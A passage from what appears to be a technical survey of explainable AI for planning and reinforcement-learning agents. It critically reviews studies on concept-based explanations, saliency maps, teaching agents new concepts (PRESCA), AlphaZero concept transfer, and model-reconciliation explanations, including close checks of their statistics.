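The result for costs is strong if the count was 16, but if it was 14, the p-value is just above the customary threshold of 0.05. The printed p-value of 0.03 matches neither count.

The correct number is probably 14. An earlier draft of the paper and a conference poster by Sreedharan and colleagues both give that number. The average completeness rating in the appendix is 3.214, which matches 14 whole-number ratings that add up to 45 but can't come from 16 or 20 such ratings. This isn't decisive, because the corresponding average for preconditions, 3.476, can't come from 19 or 20 whole-number ratings either.

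For the 19 of 20 who preferred preconditions, the published p-value is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. This is far smaller than the sign test gives, but close to the result of a one-sided t-test that counts each choice as a one or a zero, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The same t-test gives 0.036 for a count of 14 and 0.002 for 16, so it seems likely that someone calculated the published 0.03 from a count of 14, using a test poorly suited to twenty yes-or-no answers. The preference for preconditions holds under any of these corrections, but the preference for concept-based costs is better treated as a tendency that a larger study might or might not confirm.

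Ratings a little above 3 suggest that people found even the explanation they preferred somewhat incomplete. Few said what was missing, but those who did mostly wanted to know more about the game, such as which actions would have worked in the state where the foil failed. The search for a missing precondition doesn't collect that information. Half the participants in each group had some background in AI, so they were not typical members of the public.

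People's preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that it helps them understand the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a study in which people saw altered game screens that would have made an agent act differently. The screens helped participants work out the strategies of different agents, but participants weren't satisfied with the screens as explanations. People could also choose an explanation that sounds helpful and then do no better with it.

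### Stating the rule or highlighting the screen

The second user study measured what participants could do with an explanation. They played a version of Sokoban in which the player can't push the box until the switch is on. Everyone first learned five concepts and took a quiz on matching them to new game states. When a push failed, one group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map.

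To make the maps, Sreedharan and colleagues trained an agent on the game by reinforcement learning. They then used a technique from Greydanus and colleagues to highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's estimate of how well it was doing. They chose this technique because many later papers had reported that it was effective.

The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12, which left 23 people with concept explanations and 25 with saliency maps. On average, the people with concept explanations finished sooner and in fewer steps:

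| | Concept explanations | Saliency maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds | 0.021 |
| Steps to finish | 36 | 53 | 0.038 |

The threefold difference in time is less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the saliency group's average runs from about 73 to 196 seconds. With 25 people, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 150 seconds, which is larger than the average. Times can't be negative, so a few very slow players must have pulled the average up. The saliency group also took about twice as long per step, so they may have spent some of the extra time studying the pictures. The difference in steps is smaller but probably a better guide to how well people understood the puzzle.

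The cause of the difference is hard to determine. The concept explanation gave players the one hidden rule they needed to finish the game. Even a perfect saliency map could only have highlighted the switch, without showing that it had to be on. The map also explained the trained agent's estimate, while players wanted to know why the box wouldn't move.

The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that people finish a puzzle faster when someone tells them the rule. To test whether the vocabulary matters, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same rule in different terms, such as "the switch must be on" and "this cell must be pink". Because no group played without explanations, the results also don't show whether the saliency maps helped a little, had no effect or hindered players.

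Other studies also suggest that saliency maps are a weak baseline. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave 124 people different explanations of an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. According to *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues found that adding saliency maps to a selection of an agent's game states helped people no more than showing the states alone.

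### Whose words and whose question

Sreedharan and colleagues designed their method to explain decisions in the user's own terms, but none of their participants received such an explanation. The researchers supplied the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. Players supplied the concepts for Sokoban, but other people judged or used the explanations, and they had to learn the concepts first.

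The results show that people can learn a handful of unfamiliar concepts in a few minutes and use them, which is encouraging for the researchers' idea of a shared concept database. They don't show whether people would understand the answers better in their own words. People might not, if the classifier had learned something slightly different from what they meant. A quiz on ready-made definitions would not reveal that mismatch, because it only tests whether people understand the concepts they were given.

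The participants in the preference study didn't choose the foils either. They judged answers to the researchers' questions, and some may never have wondered why the character didn't walk off the edge. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which reports a trial with agents that reason from beliefs, desires and intentions, recommends ensuring that the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by letting the user specify it. The method of Sreedharan and colleagues lets users specify the foil, but their study did not use this option.

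Participants could choose an explanation, rate it, comment on it or use it to finish a game, but they couldn't contest the agent's plan or the system's model and have it changed. Because the searches had found the right answer each time, the study also couldn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. Testing whether people can contest explanations would require some explanations with mistakes and participants who knew the game well enough to object.

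### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. There have been larger studies of related systems. For example, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) recruited 131 people to work on plans with an explanation tool, which about half of them used through a large language model. That study doesn't test the searches for preconditions and costs.

The closest later test is in *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023). The system learns to match each move with a sentence giving the reasons for it, such as that a Connect 4 move takes control of the centre and makes three in a row. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent play with or without explanations, and then played three more. Das and colleagues measured how much the participants' scores improved.

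In Connect 4, with 75 people in five groups, those who read the concept explanations improved more than those who saw no explanation, the agent's next move alone, or a numerical value for every available move. Das and colleagues liken those values to the action costs in the 2022 study, but the values seem closer to the plain list of costs that the study used as its baseline, because no concept accounts for them. If so, the result gives some independent support to the idea that a reason is more useful than a number alone. The concept explanations helped about as much as ones with the correct concepts filled in, although the system retrieved the wrong explanation roughly 14% of the time.

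In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the plain concept explanations by contrast brought no significant benefit among 105 people in seven groups. The agent acts many times a second, and a reason like "this reduces your speed" is true of almost every action until the landing. Participants improved significantly only when the system both left out reasons that weren't urgent and grouped repeated actions together, as in "for the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt". A correct, plainly worded explanation can still be no help if it comes with too many others like it. Searching for a single missing precondition avoids this problem for one question, but a player who asks about every step would still run into it.

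The scores in these results came from the reward functions used to train the agents, and those functions reward the same things the explanations mention. In Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues took the concepts directly from the game's reward function. People who read the explanations were in effect learning what earned points, which may have raised their scores without making them much better at predicting the agent. The concepts came from experts and existing rules, so this study didn't test people on their own words either.

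Das and colleagues left precondition explanations out of the comparison because, they said, these require tasks with a hierarchical structure. That reason is puzzling, since the Montezuma foils were ordinary single moves. A simpler obstacle is that moves in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander are rarely impossible, so there is seldom a missing precondition to report. In Connect 4 a player can drop a piece into any column that isn't full, and in Lunar Lander every engine is always available.

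They also object to the kind of concept that the 2022 method uses. They think a concept should describe how an action helps or hinders the goal, so "king safety" qualifies in chess but a knight's position does not. "Skull on the left" would presumably fail this test. It is still enough to explain why walking left kills the character, because any player knows that dying prevents them from reaching the key. A knight's position is much less informative to someone who doesn't already know why it matters. But a player can check for a skull by looking at the screen, whereas judging whether a king is safe takes some skill at chess.

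## When the user's word is missing from the system

Sreedharan and colleagues' method can detect that its vocabulary is incomplete, but someone still has to supply the missing word and teach the system what it means. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for this teaching, PRESCA (preference specification through concept acquisition). It is for people who know exactly what they want to tell an agent, when the agent has no concept for it.

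The example is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to drop a ladder at a target. It can make a ladder from planks at a crafting station, or it can fetch a broken ladder from a storage area and repair it at the station. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area. But the user can't read the agent's internal states, and nothing in the system's vocabulary corresponds to "storage area", so the agent can't yet follow the instruction.

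### Finding the storage area through the broken ladder

The system could show the user random states and ask whether the agent is in the storage area, but most answers would be no. If the agent is there in 5% of states, the user would have to label about 2,000 states to provide 100 positive examples.

PRESCA tries to waste fewer questions by having the user say how the new concept relates to one the system already knows. Here, the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. The system lets the agent act at random until "has the broken ladder" changes from false to true. The state just before the change must be an example of "in the storage area". If T is the new concept, K is the known one, and an action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the rule is

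if K(s) is false and K(s′) is true, then T(s) is true

PRESCA reverses the search for the skull, which used known concepts to find a precondition. It starts with a precondition the user knows and uses it to find a concept.

Once the system has 40 such examples, it takes short random walks from them and has the user label the states along the way. Many of these labels should be positive, assuming that a concept that holds in one state usually still holds a few steps later. To get negative examples, the system has the user label random states, on the assumption that most concepts are rare. When it has 100 positive and 200 negative labels, it trains an image classifier on them.

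The known concept may also be several links away from the missing one. Suppose the only known concept is "has a ladder". The agent can get a ladder from planks or from the broken one, so the state before it gets a ladder is only a likely example of "has the broken ladder". The system therefore has to ask the user, then trains a rough classifier for the broken ladder and uses it to find the storage area.

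The rough classifier only has to be good enough to find examples, so the system reduces the number of labels the user must provide by generating some itself, which is called data augmentation. The user draws a box around the concept in 15 example pictures. The system compares each box with a large set of unlabelled pictures, treats the closest 5% as positive, and treats the 75% that least resemble the boxes overall as negative. Some of these labels will be wrong, so the system doesn't use them for the storage area. It also tracks how often the rough classifier's suggestions are right, and requests more labels if too many are wrong.

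This requires the user to know the game well enough to state the link correctly. If there were also broken ladders outside the storage area, the system would collect false examples without checking with the user, because it treats a link with only one cause as correct.

### From a classifier to a different route

PRESCA then trains the agent with a penalty of 2 for every state in which the classifier detects the storage area. In the test, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and each step cost 0.0045. Soni and colleagues also gave the agent 2 for picking up the broken ladder, so that without PRESCA it would always choose the route the user dislikes. Leaving out step costs and discounting, the routes compare as follows:

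| Route | Reward without PRESCA | Reward with PRESCA |
|---|---|---|
| Planks | 1 | 1 |
| Broken ladder | 1 + 2 = 3 | At most 3 − 4 = −1 |

The penalty is at least 4 because the agent is in the storage area for at least two states, one when it enters and one after it picks up the ladder. If the classifier missed one of those states, the routes would be about equal, and if it missed both, the agent would go back to the storage area. A learning agent looks for the highest reward, so it is likely to find such gaps. A few errors on states like these could defeat the instruction even if the classifier is accurate overall.

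This didn't happen in the experiment. Agents that trained with PRESCA completed the task on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent with the original rewards also completed the task on all ten, but went into the storage area every time. The number of labels depended on which concept the system knew at the start:

| Concept already known | Links to "in the storage area" | Labels | Boxes | Labels if the user draws no boxes |
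|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Has a ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder is at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

Each box saved about ten labels, so drawing one is worthwhile if it takes less than ten times as long as answering yes or no.

The figure of 303 is close to the researchers' quota of 300, so nearly every question produced a usable label. That is efficient, but it doesn't show that the classifier needed 300 labels. It also doesn't show how many labels PRESCA saved, because the researchers compared it only with the agent that ignored the preference and the version that had no boxes, and never tried asking about random states. As a rough comparison, Sreedharan and colleagues' scripts collected about 1,800 examples for most of the Montezuma concepts.

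A program played the user and answered all of these questions, labelling every state correctly and drawing every box exactly around the agent. At three seconds a label, a person would need about 19 minutes for 381 labels and would probably make some mistakes. The agent was also tested on the same maps it was trained on. It learned a table with a value for each state and action, which is no help on a new map, although the classifier might still work there.

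Soni and colleagues argue that PRESCA requires less from people than methods that have them compare clips of behaviour or rate individual actions, because those methods need feedback on the whole task, not just one preference. This is plausible for a preference that can be stated in a sentence, but they didn't test it.

### An instruction without an explanation

PRESCA changes what the agent does without explaining to the user why it went into the storage area. In the test, the reason was the bonus for the broken ladder, and a user who knew that might have preferred to remove the bonus. PRESCA also enforces the user's preference without requiring a reason, which suits someone who is entitled to decide but isn't a way to contest a decision. On a map without planks, the penalty could make doing nothing the agent's best option, and PRESCA has no way to alert the user that the preference conflicts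 with the goal.

PRESCA keeps the classifier for each new concept for later users, and the searches for preconditions and costs could also use that classifier to produce explanations.

Going the other way is harder because, when an explanation search runs out of candidates, the user may not know which word is missing and so can't say what it is linked to. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system could highlight the relevant part of the state to help the user think of the word. They add that a system interpreting something like a demonstration may not detect the gap at all. It may accept an interpretation that uses the words it already has, although the person meant something else. To guard against this, they propose that the system stay somewhat uncertain about every interpretation.

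PRESCA also can't learn every kind of concept. Its classifier processes one image at a time, so it would have the same trouble with "the skull is rolling away" as the classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge. "Facing a wall" might also be difficult, because it can stop being true after a single turn, so the random walks may produce few positive examples.

### Starting from a model that already knows the word

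Many of the words people use with an agent are everyday words for things that other programs may already recognise. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend using existing image-recognition tools for these words, because paid crowd workers have already labelled the data and people mostly agree on what the words mean. In their earlier system, EXPAND, the user names the objects that matter for an action and a ready-made detector finds them in the picture, so the user doesn't have to outline them by hand.

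A vision-language model, which learns from pictures together with text, can judge whether a picture fits a phrase, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of objects. A user could type "the robot is in the green storage area" and let the model label the states. The model's labels could replace most of the 300 that PRESCA uses for training.

The user would still need to check the result. Suppose the user checks 100 states in which the agent really is in the storage area, and the model recognises all of them. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model misses fewer than about 3% of such states. Finding 100 such states by chance is hard if the concept is rare, so a causal link like the one to the broken ladder would still be useful, but for finding test cases instead of training examples.

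The saving would also be smaller for words with a local or personal meaning. People can't tell that a green square means "storage" unless they've been told, and no general model can identify which shelf a particular household considers off limits. A description may be enough to convey the meaning, but sometimes the user will have to point to examples. Kambhampati and colleagues say that anything a system learns about the meaning of a concept will be "noisy at best", so the system should either tolerate errors or let users correct them.

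A related problem with saving concepts for later users is that the next person may mean something different by the same word. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Do You Mean?* that even one person's usage can change. They had 20 people use a scripted chatbot to plan a "good activity" for a friend, and 15 agreed with the chatbot's suggestion that "good" meant thrilling. The chatbot then mentioned that the friend loved baking and that there was a baking class, which it said was not thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class. Habibi and colleagues see this as a change in what "good" meant to the participants, but the participants may have wanted to please the friend all along and learned something new about her tastes. Either way, a classifier that had learned "good" from their first answers would have made the wrong choice. The meaning of "in the storage area" is much less likely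 to change in this way.

### Whose words should change

PRESCA leaves most of the learning to the system, as Kambhampati and colleagues think it should. They see two alternatives to communicating in human words. People could learn to understand the systems' internal representations, which they call "a rather poor way for us to design *our* future". Or people and machines could exchange raw images and videos, which they think would take people far too much mental effort. They also don't expect abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency to match human ones, so having words for those abstractions wouldn't solve the problem.

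Hewitt and colleagues also start from the mismatch, but conclude that people need new words. They expect that even where a person and a machine seem to share a concept, closer inspection would reveal differences. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea. A new name would remind them to find out where it differs.

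*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* addresses the objection that people already have all the words they need, since a long enough description can convey any idea. It accepts that this may be possible, but argues that long descriptions are cumbersome and don't combine well. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. A player with one question about a skull can put up with a long sentence, but a short new word would be more useful to someone who works with the same system every day.

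They also expect the gap between machines' concepts and human ones to widen rather than close as models grow, because a system that outperforms people probably uses distinctions people have never made.

Their experiments are useful, but they mostly address a different problem, which is how to convey a human wish to a machine, as PRESCA does. To create a word, they added an entry to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that entry, until the model favoured one kind of response over another. One test of their word for variety was a game of guessing a hidden number from 1 to 9. Without the word, the model mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses, while someone guessing at random would have a 69% chance after ten. With the word, the model's guesses became much more varied.

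Only one of their words went in the other direction. The model scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. Its scores averaged 3.8 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive, and a "not good" one was a refusal to give a recipe. The word could influence the model, but the researchers had only a first idea of what it meant, and they didn't test whether anyone else could learn to use it.

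### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Been Kim, who co-wrote the argument for new words, also worked on this study.

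The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. They found these directions by convex optimization, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn them, and novel, meaning that they contained information not present in human chess games.

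For each remaining concept, the researchers selected chess positions that illustrated it. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried further positions. All four did better after studying the solutions.

Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. All four studied the solutions, so without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier positions in the last round. The test of teachability used another AI agent, so a person might still not be able to learn the concept.

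The choice of participants also limits the result. Hewitt and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn with help what is just beyond what they can do alone. They note that the chess study recruited champions because champions were the most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's strategies. An ordinary player might learn nothing from the same positions.

The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than definitions. A player may learn to choose the right move in such positions without being able to say what the positions have in common. This knowledge is real, but it's hard to use in disputing the machine's choices or to explain to another player.

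### Objecting in old words and new ones

Chess also offers evidence on how well familiar words fit a system's internal representations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found "many strong correspondences" between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues) had less encouraging results. It tested whether six human concepts, including control of the centre, could be detected at several layers of a different network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Detection was up to about 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

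They also tested the detectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The accuracy of a detector for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 84% on ordinary chess to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers drift away from human concepts.

The decline in later layers may have a less dramatic explanation. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information about the centre after earlier layers have used it. The detectors may also be at fault. The most flexible of the three types was the least accurate, at 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from. The best solution to the formula that Lomasov and colleagues give for their most accurate type is a vector of zeros, which detects nothing, so the results must depend on some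 detail of the training that the formula leaves out. However, the decline appears with all three types, so it probably isn't due to that formula alone.

On either reading, a person who wants an explanation faces the same practical risk. A system could detect "control of the centre" in an early layer and offer it as the reason for a move that the network chose on other grounds. Because the word is familiar and correctly describes the board, the player would have no obvious reason to doubt it, whereas an unfamiliar word would at least make them ask what it meant.

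But a player can immediately dispute a claim made in familiar words. If the explanation is that the system controls the centre, a club player can look at the board and disagree. To dispute a claim made in one of AlphaZero's own concepts, the player first has to learn which positions are examples of it, and AlphaZero is the only source for that. The grandmaster study had the same problem, because it counted AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. It measured how well people could adopt AlphaZero's judgement, and a champion who rejected a move for a good reason would have been marked wrong.

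The two camps disagree less about such cases than their slogans suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that human vocabulary may be too limited to explain a superhuman system, and that the system may then have to teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does. Hewitt and colleagues want new words for human concepts as well as for machine ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often familiar words will fail. They are clearly enough for the storage area, because the preference is the user's own and the user decides what counts as entering it. Users don't define the concepts behind a strategy that AlphaZero found by itself, so a new word may be the only honest way to name the reason, even if few people can yet dispute that reason.

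## Users who know the task in less detail than the planner

A planner's model often contains every kind of fact its user thinks about, along with others the user has never considered. In that case, the system can explain its plan by telling the user some of the facts they lack or have wrong, and nobody has to invent a word or train a classifier. Choosing which facts to tell them is difficult because a full model may contain hundreds.

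### Correcting the user's model

Suppose a delivery robot takes a parcel to a laboratory through the courtyard, which takes five minutes. The user asks why it didn't use the main corridor, which would take three. The user believes a door in the corridor is open, but it is locked. The user is also wrong about the robot's battery and about which rooms have carpets. Telling the user that the door is locked is enough to make the courtyard the best route in the user's model too, so the robot doesn't need to correct the other errors.

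Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define explanations of this kind. The planner has a symbolic model of the task, M_R, and the user has another, M_H. The plan π has the lowest possible cost in M_R but not in M_H. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H, each of which makes it agree with M_R on one point, such as a fact about the starting state, a goal, a precondition, an effect or a cost. After the corrections, no other plan π′ may have a lower cost than π:

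C(π, M_H + E) = min over π′ of C(π′, M_H + E)

The shortest E that achieves this is what they call a minimally complete explanation.

The condition compares the plan with every alternative, including ones the user never mentioned. Suppose the user also thought the robot could take a four-minute route by a goods lift, not knowing that the lift is broken. After hearing about the door, they would expect the robot to take the lift. A complete explanation therefore has to mention both the door and the broken lift, although the door alone answers the question the user asked.

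To find the shortest explanation, the search tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, working out the best plan in each corrected model. Ten differences between the models give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corrections. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The shortest explanations used two or three of ten differences in block stacking, one or two of ten in a planetary rover task, and four or all five in a logistics task. Chakraborti and colleagues made the user models for these tests by deleting random parts of the planner's model, so the figures are a poor guide to the mistakes people make.

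### Explanations that stop working

The shortest explanation can fail when the user later learns more about the task. The Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. The "tuck" action does both. A user who thinks the robot can drive off without tucking asks why it tucked, and the shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate "crouch" action and the robot's plan will look wrong again.

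Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that no further correction can undo. In this example, the explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers the torso.

This second explanation doesn't mention that the arm must be tucked, so it leaves the question "why tuck rather than crouch?" unanswered, and the user could conclude that crouching would have done just as well. The definition allows this because it only rules out better plans, not equally good ones. Length alone is also a doubtful way to choose between explanations. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some model updates more than others that are equivalent in theory.

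All the corrections go from the planner to the user. If a caretaker has unlocked the door since the robot last updated its map, the user is right and the explanation is false. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user could negotiate to change the robot's model instead, but they don't work out how. The user can at least check the explanation by trying the door. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the user a more active role by turning the question into a constraint that the planner has to obey.

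### How people explained and judged routes

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people in a follow-up study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used maps of a disaster site where rubble blocked some routes. The robot's map differed from its commander's, much as in the locked-door example.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map. The researchers asked 12 of them to make the robot's plan look both possible and optimal, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. They asked the other ten to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of those explanations were minimally complete. So people can give minimally complete explanations, but they tended not to unless asked to be brief. Listing everything may have seemed reasonable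 because the maps differed in only a few places.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable, with a bonus that depended on their score. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. Their accuracy is less impressive because anyone who always answered "optimal" would have been right after every complete explanation. But participants also did well when an explanation covered only the actions in the plan and didn't establish that the plan was optimal. The results don't show how many people would have judged correctly without an explanation.

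A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects. On these maps, that raised the average cost of a plan from 5.5 to 16, while explaining the optimal plan took an average of 2.5 corrections. A compromise between the two had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to scoring that encouraged caution and to the effort of planning. Model reconciliation assumes users can work out the best plan from their own model, but correcting a fact doesn't help someone who has the right facts and can't see what follows from them. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati simplify the model to address this gap in reasoning ability.

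### Leaving facts out of a model

The user in the corridor knew that doors can be locked but was wrong about one of them. Another user might never have considered locks. This second user's model would have less detail than the planner's, but no false facts about the door.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed a method for users who know the task in less detail than the planner in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), and extended it in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). The system only has to assume that the user's model is the planner's with some facts left out. This removes the requirement for a copy of the user's model, which is rarely available.

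Leaving facts out in this way is called abstraction. To drop a set of facts Λ, the system deletes them from every state, from the goal, and from the preconditions and effects of every action. Deleting a precondition can only make an action easier to take, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstract one. But a plan may work in the abstract model only because the fact that would have blocked it is gone, so a foil can look good to the user and still fail in the full model.

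The possible user models form a lattice. The full model is at the bottom, and each link leads up to a model with one fewer fact. If users may be unaware of any of *n* facts, the complete lattice has 2ⁿ models, and the top one lacks all *n* facts.

### A short cut on Mars

In the running example, a rover has to sample a rock. Its plan is to drive to the lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. An observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. An engineer asks the more detailed question of why it doesn't drive straight there and charge from its solar panels before taking the sample.

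Sreedharan and colleagues use five facts that an observer might not know about. A smaller version with three is enough to show the method:

- Battery: taking a sample requires a charge above 75%, which the rover lacks at the start.
- Solar: charging from the panels requires that they be active, and they aren't.
- Storage: taking a sample requires an empty compartment, and the rover has one.

Three facts give eight possible user models:

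| Facts in the user's model | Drive straight to the rock | Drive there and charge from the panels |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Works | Works |
| Storage | Works | Works |
| Solar | Works | Fails |
| Solar and storage | Works | Fails |
| Battery | Fails | Works |
| Battery and storage | Fails | Works |
| Battery and solar | Fails | Fails |
| All three | Fails | Fails |

The observer believes that driving straight to the rock would work, so their model must be one of the first four. The system can't determine which, but it doesn't need to. It starts from the model with none of the three facts and tries adding each one. The foil still works with storage or solar added but fails with battery added. The system therefore explains that sampling requires a charge above 75%, which the rover lacks and can get by recharging at the lander.

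The same answer is right for the other three candidates. Whether the battery has enough charge when the rover takes the sample depends on its starting charge and how earlier actions change it, not on whether the user also knows about storage or solar panels. A fact that refutes a foil in the coarsest model therefore refutes it in any more detailed model that still lacks that fact. For the engineer's foil, the same search picks out the solar panels.

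In a complete lattice, the method hardly estimates the user's level of expertise from their questions, although Sreedharan and colleagues describe it that way. A foil that works in the user's model also works in the model at the top, so the search starts there for every user. The engineer's mention of charging strongly suggests that they know about the battery, but the system doesn't use this, and an engineer who asked the simpler question would get the same answer as a newcomer. A designer who knows more about the users can make the lattice more informative by leaving out models that none of them would have.

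### Several foils at once

A set of facts refutes a foil only if one fact in the set refutes it alone, so a single foil requires only one added fact. Choosing facts is harder when the user proposes several foils, because one fact might refute two of them and another three, and the system has to find the least demanding set that refutes them all. This is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly when there are many facts.

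A greedy search does nearly as well. At each step it adds the fact that makes the fewest changes to the user's model per foil refuted. The 2021 paper states that the total number of changes is at most ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of foils that one fact can refute. That can't be right for *k* = 1, because ln 1 is zero. The standard bound for this kind of search is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the minimum, or about 2.1 times when *k* is 4.

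The tests covered five standard planning tasks with 30 problems each. These are the averages for four foils:

| Task | Types of fact added | Changes to the user's model | Changes if the system explained everything | Exact search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 1.8 | 17 | 91 | 25 s | 10 s |
| Rover | 2.0 | 11 | 193 | 204 s | 49 s |
| Satellite | 2.3 | 43 | 63 | 19 s | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 1.7 | 29 | 154 | 25 s | 12 s |
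| Sokoban | 2.2 | 136 | 221 | 9 s | 5 s |

The first three columns of figures are for the exact search. The greedy search's explanations had costs between 1% and 7% higher. For a single foil, the greedy search was sometimes slower because it first computes which foils each fact refutes.

An explanation that adds few types of fact can still be long, because a single type, such as where the boxes are, can change the preconditions and effects of many actions. In Sokoban, adding about two types of fact brought 136 changes, more than anyone would want to read in full. The researchers took the foils from plans they generated in randomly chosen abstract models, so the tests measure computing time and explanation length rather than how well the method handles people's questions.

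The 2021 paper extends the method to foils that work but have a higher cost than the plan. When the user's model merges several states into one, an action gets the lowest cost it has in any of them, as with the cost bounds in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding facts can then raise the foil's cost but never lower it, and the search adds them until the foil costs more than the plan. The greedy search loses its guarantee because two facts may raise the cost only when added together, for instance if an action has a high cost only for a heavy load on a steep slope.

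The method can also handle users with false beliefs, like the one about the door. In this case, the system doesn't assume that any of the user's beliefs are correct. It includes every fact in the lattice and explains all the uses of each fact it selects, which overrides whatever the user believed about that fact. This makes the explanation longer, and it may repeat much of what the user already knows.

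### Whether less detail is easier

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their assumption that people find abstract models easier to work with. They had 28 students play the same kind of Sokoban as in the saliency-map study, with a switch to turn on first. The students didn't know the rules, and saw an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. Half saw the entire model, with every fact about the current state and every failed precondition. The other half saw a version that left out most of the facts.

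| | Full model | Abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 201 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Overall workload | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Mental demand (part of workload) | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The workload figures come from a standard NASA questionnaire. Mental demand accounts for nearly all of the difference in workload, as the researchers expected. They call the difference between the groups significant but give no test or measure of spread. With 14 people in each group, a few slow players could have produced the difference in time.

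The study also left out the search, the part of the method that chooses what to add. Instead, the researchers simulated the failed move in the full model and picked one of its failed preconditions at random. The results therefore support showing people less, but don't show whether the search finds the right level for a particular person. A fairer test would compare the search's explanation with a short one at the wrong level, such as one about solar panels for someone who has never thought about the battery.

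### Learning what to tell people from their reactions

Both methods so far need the user's model to resemble the planner's in form. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, do without a written user model and learn from people's reactions instead. Someone first writes a list of messages that the system could give. People then watch the robot, read some of the messages, and label each of its steps as understandable or not. From these labels, the system learns to predict whether a given step will puzzle someone who has read a given set of messages. To explain a run, it chooses the set that minimises

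cost of the messages + α × number of steps predicted to puzzle the user

where α sets how much the system should say to avoid one puzzling step.

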